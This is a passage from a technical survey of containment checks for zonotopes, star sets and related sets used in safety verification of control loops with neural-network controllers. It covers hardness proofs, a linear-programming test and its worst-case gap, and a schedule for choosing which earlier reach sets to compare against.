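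Sadraddini and Tedrake point out an important exception. If the vectors of the outer star set are linearly independent, each point has only one possible list of coefficients. In n dimensions with n independent vectors, the tool can invert the matrix V of those vectors and rewrite the constraints Cα ≤ d as

CV⁻¹(x − c) ≤ d.

This is an H-polytope with as many inequalities as before, so the check is easy again.

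The exception covers some sets that verification tools produce. Tran and colleagues' exact method adds a constraint at each split but no new coefficient. So if the plant is linear and there is no disturbance, a run that starts from an n-dimensional box has n coefficients in every piece at every step. Each piece converts directly to an H-polytope as long as its matrix stays invertible. Disturbances add new coefficients, as do methods that enclose an unstable neuron instead of splitting, and this conversion then fails. Comparing a set with a union of pieces is a separate, hard problem.

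### Zonotopes and a matrix norm

*On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) proves that deciding whether one zonotope contains another is co-NP-complete. For any point, a linear program finds the smallest factor by which the outer zonotope must be scaled about its centre to reach that point. The containment factor is the largest such value over all points of the inner zonotope, and containment holds exactly when this factor is at most 1.

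When the centres coincide, r also has a formula in terms of support functions:

r = max over ℓ ≠ 0 of (|ℓᵀg_1| + … + |ℓᵀg_m|) / (|ℓᵀh_1| + … + |ℓᵀh_l|).

Kulmburg and colleagues show that if the centres differ, the tool can append c − d to the inner generators and use the same formula. The ratio is quick to compute for any given direction ℓ, but finding the worst direction is difficult.

Kulmburg and colleagues prove the hardness by connecting r to a matrix norm. For a matrix A, the norm in question is

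‖A‖ = max of |(As)_1| + … + |(As)_n|, over all vectors s with entries 1 or −1.

Computing it is NP-hard. With m columns there are 2^m choices of s, and a sign that makes one row's sum large may make another's small.

The proof builds two zonotopes in n + 1 dimensions, with the last coordinate treated as height. The outer zonotope is centred at height n on the vertical axis and has 2n generators, ½(e_i, 1) and ½(−e_i, 1). Its cross-section at height 1 is the set |x_1| + … + |x_n| ≤ 1, and every cross-section between heights 1 and 2n − 1, inclusive, contains that set.

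The inner zonotope has the same centre. Its generators are the columns of A, placed horizontally, and one vertical generator of length n − 1. It is therefore a prism from height 1 to height 2n − 1, whose base is the set of points As with every entry of s between −1 and 1. The prism fits if and only if its base fits at height 1, which means ‖A‖ ≤ 1. For example, if A is t times the 2-by-2 identity matrix, the base is a square with a corner at (t, t), so the prism fits when 2t ≤ 1.

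A fast containment check could thus find ‖A‖ by repeatedly rescaling A and testing whether the prism still fits. The two zonotopes share a centre, and the outer one has 2n generators in n + 1 dimensions, so the problem remains hard even with equal centres and fewer than two outer generators per dimension. Kulmburg and Althoff's earlier proof used a cube as the inner set, so even checking a box against a zonotope is hard.

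### How closely an algorithm can approximate r

An approximate value of r would often be enough. If r is 0.3, a tool that overestimates it by a factor of at most three returns at most 0.9, which is still below 1. But Kulmburg and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within any constant factor unless NP = RP, which most researchers believe is false. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never returns "yes" wrongly and returns "yes" at least half the time when that is the correct answer.

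This proof uses a different norm, the q-norm (|y_1|^q + … + |y_n|^q)^(1/q), for some q between 1 and 2. A matrix B can be drawn at random so that the sum of the absolute values of the entries of By is nearly equal to the q-norm of y. With suitable generators, r then approximates the largest factor by which a matrix A can stretch a vector in the q-norm. Approximating that factor within any constant is NP-hard. The assumption involves RP because B is random. The theorem also holds when the two zonotopes have the same centre.

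The theorem allows approximation factors that grow with the size of the problem. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives the best known polynomial-time guarantee, with a factor proportional to √(n/log n) in n dimensions. The algorithm samples points of the inner zonotope in random directions drawn from a carefully chosen distribution and tests whether each point lies in the outer set. If all of them do, it reports that the inner zonotope fits inside the outer set enlarged by this factor.

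For a safety proof, this has two drawbacks. The algorithm can report containment without enlargement only if the inner set is much smaller than the outer one. The report may also be wrong, with a small probability that the user chooses in advance. Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear-programming test never wrongly reports containment.

### Exact algorithms and their sizes

Since r is the maximum of a convex function over the inner zonotope, it occurs at a corner. One exact algorithm therefore tries all 2^m ways to set the m inner coefficients to 1 or −1 and solves a linear program for each. Many of these sign vectors do not give corners. In four dimensions, a zonotope with 20 generators has 1,048,576 sign vectors but at most 2,320 corners, so listing only the corners leaves far fewer linear programs to solve.

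The other exact algorithm lists the facets of the outer zonotope, which are its flat faces of dimension n − 1. Each facet is parallel to n − 1 linearly independent generators. For every such choice, the tool finds a direction ℓ perpendicular to all of them and checks

|ℓᵀ(c − d)| + |ℓᵀg_1| + … + |ℓᵀg_m| ≤ |ℓᵀh_1| + … + |ℓᵀh_l|.

If the outer zonotope is full-dimensional and the inequality holds for every direction, the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one. Each direction is normal to two opposite facets, so an outer zonotope with m generators has at most 2·C(m, n − 1) facets, where C(m, n − 1) is the number of ways to choose n − 1 of the m generators.

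Suppose the outer zonotope has centre 0 and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1). The directions perpendicular to these generators are (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the right-hand side is 1 for both. For an inner square of half-width 0.5 centred at the origin, the left-hand sides are 0.5 and 1, so the square just fits. For a half-width of 0.6 they are 0.6 and 1.2, so the square does not fit, even though the outer zonotope is wider than it in both coordinates.

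The following table gives the number of cases for each algorithm when both zonotopes have m generators.

| Dimension n | Generators m | Sign vectors | Facets, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,280 |
| 10 | 12 | 4,096 | 440 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 335,920 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10^15 | about 5 billion |

Zonotopes can reach these sizes quickly. If a ten-dimensional run starts with ten generators and each step adds ten more for disturbances and approximation errors, the enclosure has 50 generators after four steps. Checking its 2.5 billion directions at a million per second would take about 42 minutes for one pair of sets.

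Kulmburg and Althoff timed both algorithms on a laptop, using random zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions. The corner method already took up to 120 seconds in six dimensions. The facet method ran out of memory above ten dimensions because it stored all the facets before checking any. Checking each facet as soon as it is found would reduce memory use but not running time.

In the same six-dimensional test, a global optimiser took less than 20 seconds to search for a sign vector whose point lies outside the outer zonotope. Finding such a point disproves containment. However, the search stops after a fixed number of attempts, and failing to find a point by then does not prove containment, so a safety proof cannot rest on this method.

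Exact zonotope containment takes polynomial time in any fixed dimension n, because the number of facets grows at most in proportion to m^(n−1). It also takes polynomial time if either zonotope has a fixed number of generators. *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014) gives the corresponding result for an H-polytope in a V-polytope of fixed dimension, where a tool can convert one description into the other in polynomial time. This argument does not apply to star sets, because even in the plane a star set can have exponentially many corners relative to its number of coefficients.

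### Give the outer sets few inequalities

A tool can avoid the hard cases by simplifying only the enclosures it will use as outer sets. For example, it can enclose a ten-dimensional zonotope in one with only ten linearly independent generators, which has 20 facets, or in a template polyhedron.

The tool must then continue the run from the larger set. Otherwise the chain of inclusions breaks, as it does in runs that mix concrete and symbolic steps.

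Wrapping adds states the loop may never reach, so the choice of directions matters. In the earlier example of the square that rotates into a diamond, a box around the diamond is larger than the original square. But a template with eight directions, four along the axes and four along the diagonals, represents both shapes exactly. The containment check then takes eight comparisons, and wrapping adds no states.

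### Zonotope containment as network verification

The facet algorithm is polynomial for each fixed dimension, but its exponent grows with the dimension. A running time such as 2^n·m² would be far better than m^(n−1), because the dimension would no longer affect the exponent of m. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues asked in *Open Problem* (2025) whether zonotope containment is one of them.

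There is almost certainly no fixed-parameter algorithm, with the dimension as the parameter, for checking whether one zonotope contains another. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025, for ICLR 2026) proves that deciding non-containment is W[1]-hard in the dimension. A fixed-parameter algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in the class W[1], which researchers consider very unlikely.

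They also prove a sharper bound under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that any algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT takes at least exponential time in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent in the running time of any exact algorithm grows at least linearly with the dimension. Enumeration is therefore close to the best possible, although it remains open whether an exponent such as n/2 can be achieved.

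The proof relies on an equivalence between zonotopes and ReLU networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no constants, which Froese and colleagues count as two layers because they include the output layer:

g(x) = ReLU(w_1ᵀx) + … + ReLU(w_pᵀx) − ReLU(v_1ᵀx) − … − ReLU(v_qᵀx).

The term ReLU(wᵀx) = max(0, wᵀx) is the support function, in direction x, of the line segment from 0 to w. Support functions add up under Minkowski sums, so the positive terms add up to the support function of a zonotope Z⁺, the Minkowski sum of their segments from 0 to w_i. The negative terms define a zonotope Z⁻ in the same way, and the output g(x) is the support function of Z⁺ minus that of Z⁻.

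If Z⁺ lies inside Z⁻, this difference is never positive. If some point of Z⁺ lies outside Z⁻, a flat boundary separates that point from Z⁻, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary gives a positive output.

For example, let

g(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2).

Here Z⁺ is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and Z⁻ is the unit square. The segment is a diagonal of the square, so g is never positive. If the first term becomes ReLU(1.2x_1 + x_2), the segment ends at (1.2, 1), outside the square, and g(1, 0) = 0.2.

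Any two zonotopes can be written in this form, with a few extra neurons to account for their centres. A tool could therefore check containment with the verifier it already has for its controller. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies g(x) by the same number, so the verifier only has to prove that g ≤ 0 on the faces of a box around the origin.

To prove the hardness result, Froese and colleagues encode a graph problem in such a network. Given a graph whose nodes have k colours, the problem is to decide whether k nodes, one of each colour, are all connected to one another. The network has one input per colour, and each node has a numerical label. For each colour, some neurons produce a peak of height 1 whenever that colour's input equals the label of a node of that colour. For each pair of colours, other neurons produce a peak whenever the two inputs have the same sum as the labels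 of two connected nodes. They choose the labels so that no two pairs have the same sum.

With three colours, there are three peaks for nodes and three for pairs, so the total reaches 6 exactly when the graph contains the required group and is at most 5 otherwise. Subtracting 5 makes the output positive only if the group exists. Adding one input removes the constants from the network, so a search for k connected nodes becomes a containment problem in only k + 1 dimensions.

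The result concerns exact answers, but Froese and colleagues also describe a randomised approximation algorithm. It replaces a zonotope with a similar one that has few generators, then lists the corners of the replacement. Applied to r, it gives an estimate that is, with high probability, within any chosen percentage of the true value. The exponent of m in its running time does not grow with the dimension. The estimate can help a tool find promising pairs of sets, but it does not prove containment.

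### Polynomial and hybrid zonotopes

For some richer representations of the inner set, checking containment is hard even when the outer set is an H-polytope. A polynomial zonotope, for example, may contain products of coefficients. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that maximising a linear function over such a set is NP-hard, even if every term is a product of just two coefficients.

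The matrix norm from the zonotope proof shows why. Suppose one coordinate of the set is the sum of all terms A_ij α_i β_j, with every α_i and β_j between −1 and 1. For fixed β, the sum is largest when each α_i is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the i-th entry of Aβ, so the maximum is the sum of the absolute values of these entries. Maximising over β as well gives exactly ‖A‖. Checking a polynomial zonotope against a single inequality or an unsafe half-space can therefore be as hard as checking one ordinary zonotope against another. A sound alternative is to enclose the inner polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one before comparing it with an H-polytope, though the enclosure adds some extra states.

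In a hybrid zonotope, some coefficients range from −1 to 1, others must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations may link them. According to *Moving Horizon Estimation of Hybrid Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026), hybrid zonotopes can represent any finite union of bounded polytopes. A single one can therefore represent all the pieces that a tool creates when it splits at unstable neurons.

The compact storage makes later checks take more computation. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) shows that testing whether a point belongs to the set requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Evaluating the support function also requires solving one. Solvers can handle many such programs, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of two-valued coefficients. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope lies inside a 12-dimensional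 box takes up to 24 of these programs.

Checking containment in a hybrid zonotope is at least as hard as checking containment in an ordinary one, since an ordinary zonotope is a hybrid zonotope without two-valued coefficients. It may well be harder, because confirming that a point lies outside a hybrid zonotope can require ruling out every combination of the two-valued coefficients, whereas one linear program is enough for an ordinary zonotope.

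## Run a cheap check that never wrongly says yes

Checking containment exactly may take too long when the outer set is a zonotope or a star set. A tool can instead use a fast check that misses some containments, as long as every "yes" is correct. If the check misses a containment, the tool can compute another enclosure and try again, but a wrong "yes" would invalidate the safety proof. The best-known check of this kind is the linear-programming test of Sadraddini and Tedrake.

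### One matrix for the whole inner set

Let the inner zonotope have centre c and m generators, which form the columns of a matrix G. Let the outer zonotope have centre d and l generators, the columns of H. The test looks for a matrix Γ with l rows and m columns, and a list β of l numbers, such that

HΓ = G and Hβ = c − d,

and such that every row i satisfies

|β_i| + |Γ_i1| + … + |Γ_im| ≤ 1.

If Γ and β exist, the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one. To see why, take any point c + Gα of the inner zonotope, where every entry of α is between −1 and 1. Then

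c + Gα = d + (c − d) + Gα = d + H(β + Γα).

So β + Γα is a list of outer coefficients that produces this point. The absolute value of its i-th entry is at most the i-th row sum, which is at most 1, so the outer zonotope contains the point.

The outer zonotope again has generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), the inner square has half-width 0.5, and both have centre 0. The square's generators are (0.5, 0), which is half the first outer generator, and (0, 0.5), which is half the second minus half the first. So Γ has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.5), with absolute sums 1 and 0.5, and the test passes. For half-width 0.6, the first sum is 1.2. No other Γ is possible because the two outer generators are linearly independent, so the test correctly fails.

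Finding Γ and β is a linear program. The equations are linear, and a solver can handle the absolute values by writing each entry as the difference of two non-negative numbers. Minimising the largest row sum gives more information than only checking whether it can be at most 1. By the argument above, the minimum, r_LP, is never smaller than the containment factor r, so r_LP ≤ 1 proves containment.

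Γ and β together have l(m + 1) unknown entries, which must satisfy n(m + 1) equations. Two ten-dimensional zonotopes with 50 generators each give 2,550 unknowns and 510 equations. For the same pair, the facet method has to check about 2.5 billion directions. Kulmburg and colleagues estimate that the check takes about (ml)^3.5 operations, or (mn)^3.5 if the tool solves an equivalent dual program instead. Doubling the number of generators in both zonotopes multiplies the first estimate by 128 and the second by about 11.

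Once a solver has found Γ and β, anyone can check them by multiplying matrices and adding up rows. Hellwig and colleagues set the limit on the row sums slightly below 1 to allow for rounding errors in the solver's answer.

### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

Let the inner star set consist of the points c + Vα with Aα ≤ a, and the outer one of the points d + Wγ with Bγ ≤ b. Sadraddini and Tedrake's general test looks for Γ, β and a matrix Λ with no negative entries such that

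WΓ = V, Wβ = c − d, ΛA = BΓ and Λa ≤ b − Bβ.

As before, the first two equations make β + Γα a list of outer coefficients for the point c + Vα. The other two conditions ensure that the outer set allows these coefficients:

B(β + Γα) = Bβ + ΛAα ≤ Bβ + Λa ≤ b.

If the constraints only keep each coefficient between −1 and 1, this reduces to the row-sum test for zonotopes.

Λ has one entry for each pair of an outer and an inner inequality, so it usually contains most of the program's variables. For two ten-dimensional star sets with 50 coefficients and 150 inequalities each, Λ has 22,500 entries, while Γ and β together have 2,550.

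A constrained zonotope needs less. It is a zonotope whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations, say Fα = θ for the inner set and F′γ = θ′ for the outer one. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) uses the zonotope test with one extra matrix Π, which must satisfy

F′Γ = ΠF and F′β + Πθ = θ′.

These conditions guarantee that β + Γα satisfies the outer equations whenever α satisfies the inner ones. However, the row sums allow α to take any value in the box, so the test can fail even when the outer set contains the inner one. For example, if the inner set is all α_1 + α_2 with α_1 + α_2 = 0, which is just the point 0, and the outer set is the interval [−1, 1], then Γ has to be the row (1, 1). Its sum is 2, so this test fails. The general test for star sets passes because Λ can use the equation.

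The result can also depend on how a tool represents the outer set. Sadraddini and Tedrake test whether the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a thin box contains itself. They write the inner copy as an H-polytope and the outer copy as a star set with separate coefficients for the triangle and the box. The test fails to confirm containment until they shrink the inner copy to 0.68 of its size. This matters for control loops because a tool that adds a disturbance at each step stores its star sets as such sums. But if both copies have the same coefficients and constraints, the test passes because Γ can be the identity matrix.

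### A false "no" from start to finish

The zonotope test can fail in three dimensions with only three inner and four outer generators. Let both centres be 0, and let

G have rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1),

H have rows (1, 0, 0, −1), (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 0, 1, −1).

First compute r. Outer coefficients γ produce a point x when γ_1 − γ_4 = x_1, γ_2 − γ_4 = x_2 and γ_3 − γ_4 = x_3. The solutions are

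γ = (x_1 + t, x_2 + t, x_3 + t, t), for any number t.

The free number t comes from the kernel of H, the set of coefficient lists that H maps to 0. Here the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1). The best t centres the four numbers x_1, x_2, x_3 and 0 around zero, so the largest coefficient is half the distance between the highest and lowest.

The maximum over the inner zonotope occurs at a corner, so we only need to try the eight sign vectors s. This table lists four of them, and the other four are their negatives.

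| Sign vector s | Point Gs | Best t | Largest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | (2, 2, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, −2) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | −1 | 1 |

Every corner needs a largest coefficient of exactly 1, so r = 1 and the inner zonotope fits, with all its corners on the boundary of the outer one.

Now run the program. Each column of Γ must produce one column of G, so each has its own free number, t_1, t_2 or t_3. The four row sums are

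|1 + t_1| + |1 + t_2| + |t_3|,

|1 + t_1| + |t_2| + |t_3 − 1|,

|t_1| + |1 + t_2| + |t_3 − 1|,

|t_1| + |t_2| + |t_3|.

The terms with t_1 add up to 2(|1 + t_1| + |t_1|), which is at least 2. The same holds for t_2 and t_3, so the four sums total at least 6, and the largest is at least 1.5. Setting t_1 = t_2 = −0.5 and t_3 = 0.5 makes all four sums exactly 1.5. So r_LP = 1.5, and the test returns "no" although containment holds.

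The kernel explains the gap. At each corner, only the t in the table keeps all four coefficients between −1 and 1. This t is −1 if at least two of s_1, s_2 and −s_3 are 1, and 1 otherwise. But the program can only use t = t_1s_1 + t_2s_2 + t_3s_3, and no formula of this form gives the required value at every corner. The closest is −(s_1 + s_2 − s_3)/2, which gives −1.5 when s_1, s_2 and −s_3 are all 1 and −0.5 when only two are, although t must be −1 in both cases.

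The program requires a single affine rule that supplies suitable outer coefficients for every inner point, while containment requires only that such coefficients exist for each point. When the outer generators are linearly independent, each point has at most one set of coefficients, so the two requirements are equivalent.

In suitable coordinates, the inner zonotope is a cube and the outer one is a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve identical rhombic faces. The edges of the cube are the short diagonals of these faces. The cube therefore lies inside the dodecahedron, but the program confirms this only for a cube with edges two-thirds as long.

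### How far off the program can be

Kulmburg and colleagues prove that

r ≤ r_LP ≤ √m · r,

where m is the number of inner generators. If the centres differ, c − d counts as one more generator. In the example, √3 is about 1.73 and the actual ratio is 1.5. The bound also makes some negative answers reliable, since r_LP > √m proves that containment fails. With 50 generators and a shared centre, values between 1 and about 7.1 settle nothing.

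They derive the bound from a general theorem on matrix norms, but for zonotopes random signs are enough. The proof starts from the dual program, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value. The dual picks a separate direction y_j for each inner generator g_j and maximises

g_1ᵀy_1 + … + g_mᵀy_m.

Its only constraint is on the outer generators. Each h_i has a largest value among |h_iᵀy_1|, …, |h_iᵀy_m|, and the sum of these maxima over all h_i must be at most 1.

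The formula for r is similar but allows only one direction ℓ, and takes the ratio of |g_1ᵀℓ| + … + |g_mᵀℓ| to |h_1ᵀℓ| + … + |h_lᵀℓ|. So we can combine the best y_j into one direction with random signs, ℓ = s_1y_1 + … + s_my_m.

- For each j, the average of |g_jᵀℓ| is at least |g_jᵀy_j|, because the other terms average out to zero. The numerator is therefore at least r_LP on average.
- For each i, the average of |h_iᵀℓ| is at most the square root of the sum of the squares of h_iᵀy_1, …, h_iᵀy_m. This is at most √m times the largest of their absolute values, so the denominator is at most √m on average.

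Some choice of signs must then give a ratio of at least r_LP/√m, and r is at least as large as that ratio.

The dual also shows when the program is exact. Kulmburg and colleagues prove that r_LP = r if the best directions y_j are all the same up to sign. A tool can check this in the dual solution after solving, and if the directions agree, a value above 1 proves that containment fails. In the cube example, the dual assigns each of the cube's three generators its own axis, so the directions differ as much as possible.

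When the outer set is a parallelotope, meaning a zonotope with exactly n linearly independent generators, the condition fails only if part of the inner set lies outside it. In this case, Γ = H⁻¹G and β = H⁻¹(c − d) are the only solutions. For any row, some choice of signs gives all the terms the same sign, so a row sum above 1 corresponds to an actual point outside. The check requires only one matrix inversion and no optimisation.

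In practice the program usually does much better than √m suggests. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each, and measured the loss 1 − r/r_LP. The loss was below 1% for nearly 98% of them and never above 10%, though it tended to grow somewhat with the dimension. In two dimensions they found no true containment that the program failed to confirm, and the three-dimensional failure they report has a loss of only 0.85%.

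The loss in the cube example is 33%, so the 10% figure describes random generators and is not a bound on the loss. Random generators almost never line up the way a cube and its diagonals do, but a verifier's generators are less random, since every box of disturbances or approximation errors adds generators along the axes.

### Checks that take less work than the program

Comparing the sets' bounding boxes is the quickest check, but it does not prove that one set contains the other. For example, the square of half-width 0.6 fits in the bounding box of the zonotope with generators (1, 0) and (1, 1), but not in the zonotope itself.

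Comparing boxes can still quickly rule out containment. If the inner set extends further than the outer one along any axis, or in any other direction, containment fails.

Enlarging only the inner set keeps the check sound and makes the linear program smaller. A box around a ten-dimensional zonotope with 50 generators has only ten, so if the outer set also has 50, the number of unknowns drops from 2,550 to 550. In four dimensions, the tool can also test the box exactly by solving one linear program for each of its 16 corners. A template polyhedron around the inner set is tighter than a box but lacks these advantages, because it is generally neither a zonotope nor a set with few corners.

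The tool can also skip the optimisation and guess Γ, since any Γ and β that satisfy the conditions prove containment. One candidate is Γ = H⁺G with β = H⁺(c − d), where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. If the outer generators span the whole space, both equations hold, and the tool only has to add up the rows. The guess may be worse than the optimum, but in the cube example both give 1.5.

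Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, build their sets around a fast check of this kind. Their CH-zonotope is the Minkowski sum of a zonotope and a box. The outer set must have an invertible generator matrix H, and its box has half-widths b_i. If the inner set's box has half-widths b′_i, the check first computes what the outer box leaves uncovered in each coordinate:

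e_i = max(0, |c_i − d_i| + b′_i − b_i).

The check then treats each e_i as one more inner generator along the i-th axis, multiplies all inner generators by H⁻¹, and accepts if the absolute values in each row of the result sum to at most 1.

This check is sound, but it can miss containments that the linear program would find, even in one dimension. For example, suppose the outer set is the interval [−2, 2], made from a generator of length 1 plus a box of half-width 1. If the inner set is the same interval stored as a single generator of length 2, the row sum is 2 and the check fails. Storing it as a box of half-width 2 instead gives e = 1 and a row sum of 1, so the check passes. It therefore helps to move any inner generator that is parallel to an axis into the box before checking.

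In return, the check is very fast. If the number of generators is proportional to the dimension, doubling the dimension multiplies the work by 8. Müller and colleagues estimate a factor of about 64 for the linear program, which they consider intractable beyond roughly 50 dimensions.

To keep H invertible, the method regularly replaces the k generators of a set with n new ones. It writes each old generator as a combination of n chosen directions, adds up the absolute values of the coefficients for each direction, and scales that direction by the total. The resulting set contains the old one, and the run continues from the new set.

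They also used the method on image classifiers that apply one layer repeatedly until its output settles, and so need a containment check much like a control loop's. On each of seven networks with 40 to 800 internal dimensions, the check found containment for all 100 test images. Containment did not guarantee that the tool could prove the property they wanted. With plain boxes, the check still found containment for all 100 images on one of these networks, but the sets were too loose for the tool to certify any image. With CH-zonotopes, it certified 30.

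### Exact search and random sampling

If r_LP lies between 1 and √m, a tool can look for an exact answer. In *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff improve on the method that tries every sign vector. Here, the size of a vector is the factor by which the outer zonotope, centered at the origin, must be scaled to reach that vector.

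The search chooses the signs of the inner generators one at a time, from the largest generator to the smallest. At each stage it computes the size of the partial sum, including c − d. If that size exceeds 1, the partial sum gives a point of the inner zonotope that lies outside the outer one, and the search returns "no". If the size of the partial sum plus the sizes of all remaining generators is at most 1, no choice of the remaining signs can lead outside, so the search skips that branch. If no branches remain, the search returns "yes", which proves that the inner zonotope lies inside the outer one.

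The search is quick when the inner set is much smaller or much larger than the outer one, and slow when many corners are close to the boundary. The cube example is a worst case. Each generator has size 0.5, so the bound stays at 1.5 until the last sign, and the search has to visit all eight corners before it returns the correct "yes".

For five-dimensional zonotopes with ten generators each, the search took 0.47 seconds on average, and the linear-programming test took about half that time. In another test, the search took 0.84 seconds to confirm that a quadrotor's final reach set, which had 600 generators, was inside a target ellipsoid. Having a formula for the size of a vector relative to an ellipsoid helped speed up the search.

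Random sampling can also disprove containment, because a single violation is enough. One method tests random corners of the inner zonotope. Another compares the two sets in random facet directions, each given by n − 1 of the outer generators. With 10,000 samples on the same five-dimensional problem, the corner method took 3.2 seconds and the facet method 0.09 seconds.

There are only 210 ways to choose four of ten generators, so the 10,000 samples almost certainly covered every choice many times. Listing each choice once would take about a fiftieth as many checks and give an exact answer, so the facet method may not be as clear a winner as it looks.

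When sampling finds no violation, it can at best give a probability. Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff prove a dimension-dependent bound for a variant that draws points uniformly from the outer set and derives a direction from each. If containment failed in five dimensions, the probability that all 10,000 samples would give ratios of at most 0.5 is at most about 4%. In ten dimensions the bound is 99.9%, so the same result would be almost no evidence of containment.

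They state the same bound for randomly chosen facets, but it does not hold in general for them. For example, an outer zonotope in the plane can be almost a square of half-width 1, with one vertical generator and 999 tiny, nearly horizontal ones. If the inner set is a box with half-width 1.5 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, it sticks out to the left and right, but this is detectable only in the direction perpendicular to the vertical generator. Each sample picks that generator with probability 1/1000. After 100 samples, the method still misses the violation about 90% of the time, while the stated bound gives more than 99.9% confidence in containment.

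The algorithm of Eisenbrand and colleagues is designed for such lopsided cases because it adapts. It draws a random direction and builds a point of the inner zonotope by giving each generator a coefficient based on how well it aligns with that direction. It then shortens the generators that aligned best, rescales the rest of the problem and repeats. Any such point that lies outside the outer set proves that containment fails.

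If none does, the algorithm can confirm containment only in an enlarged outer set, and only with high probability. The theorem does not give the constant in front of the enlargement factor √(n/log n), so a user cannot tell how much smaller the inner set would have to be. No algorithm can improve on the √(n/log n) factor if it only tests whether given points lie in the outer set and uses polynomially many tests. For a safety proof, the method is useful only for finding counterexamples.

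### A test for polynomial zonotopes that can wrongly return "yes"

*Inclusion conditions for the Constrained Polynomial Zonotopic case* (Gheorghe, Alanwar and Stoican, 2026) extends the linear-programming test to sets whose points and constraints may contain products and powers of the coefficients. It keeps the equations for Γ and β but replaces the limit on the row sums with an inequality that involves logarithms and the exponents of the outer set.

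The test gave the right answer in all six comparisons among three nested sets in the plane, with each pair checked in both directions. Each comparison took at most 1.34 seconds. CORA's built-in check took 9 to 11 seconds per comparison and returned "no" every time, so it missed all three true containments.

The conditions do not imply containment. Let the inner set be all numbers λ in [−1, 1], and let the outer set be all their squares λ², which form the interval [0, 1]. With Γ = 1 and β = 0, the equations hold, the row sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so all the conditions are met. But the inner set contains −1, which is not in the outer set.

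The proof fails at the step where it takes absolute values. That step shows that any suitable outer coefficient lies between −1 and 1, but not that one exists. For the point −1, the outer coefficient would have to satisfy λ² = −1, which no real number does.

For now, it is therefore safer to return "no", as CORA does. When all exponents are 1, the conditions of Gheorghe and colleagues reduce to the test for constrained zonotopes, which is sound. For polynomial zonotopes with higher exponents, a tool can enclose both sets in ordinary zonotopes and check containment between those, provided it then continues the run from the zonotope that encloses the outer set.

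### Which check to try first

For a zonotope inside another convex set, a sensible order is:

1. If the outer set is a box, a template polyhedron or another H-polytope, compare the inner set's support function with each inequality. This is exact.
2. If the outer set is a parallelotope, multiply the inner generators and c − d by H⁻¹ and add up the rows. This is exact too.
3. If the outer set is a full-dimensional zonotope with l generators, compute the number of ways to choose n − 1 of them. If it is below about a million, go through all the facet directions. With 50 generators in four dimensions, there are only 19,600.
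4. Otherwise, compare the two sets along the axes and in a few hundred random facet directions, and stop if the inner set extends further in any of them.
5. Run the linear program. A value of at most 1 proves containment, and a value above √m disproves it, or above √(m + 1) if the centres differ.
6. If the value is in between, compute the next enclosure and return to step 4. Use the exact search, with a time limit, only if the next enclosure would take longer to compute than the search.

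For star sets, only steps 1 and 5 apply. The general test replaces the row sums, and any value above 1 is inconclusive.

Step 6 puts the exact search last because a false "no" often delays the proof by only a few steps. Suppose each enclosure is 0.8 times the size of the previous one, with the same shape and centre. If the program overestimates r by a factor of 1.5, as in the cube example, it confirms containment at most two steps late. Even the largest possible error with 50 generators, a factor of about 7.1, delays the "yes" by at most nine steps.

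With disturbances, the enclosures eventually stop shrinking, and r_LP may settle just above 1. If it does, waiting longer doesn't help, and the exact search is worth the time it takes.

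## Decide which earlier sets to compare with

The k enclosures stored during a run, X_0 to X_{k−1}, form k(k−1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later set. Without sensor noise, the adaptive-cruise-control runs of Bacci and colleagues closed after 467 steps on average, and a run of that length has 109,278 pairs. At a quarter of a second per check, comparing them all would take more than seven hours.

When reach sets are enclosed step by step, one enclosure that falls inside an earlier one is enough for the proof, so skipping comparisons is always sound. The only risk is that skipping may delay the proof or prevent it from being completed.

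### Which single sets to try

Comparing X_k with X_0 first makes sense because that check usually takes the least computation, but it never passes for a loop that settles outside X_0.

Comparing X_k with only the previous set, X_{k−1}, works well for loops whose reach sets shrink steadily towards a point, but it can fail at every step for loops that rotate. In the earlier example of the rotating square, every set sticks out of the one before it, although X_2 fits inside X_0. Comparing with the last two sets would be enough here, but in general nobody knows in advance how many sets to keep.

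The tool can avoid this by borrowing an idea from cycle-detection algorithms. It compares X_2 with X_1, then X_3 and X_4 with X_2, then X_5 to X_8 with X_4, and so on, doubling the index of the outer set each time. This takes one check per step. If the tool is monotone and X_k fits inside some earlier set, this schedule finds a containment before step 3k. For the rotating square, it finds one at step 4 instead of step 2. Without monotonicity, this bound is not guaranteed, but a "yes" is still correct.

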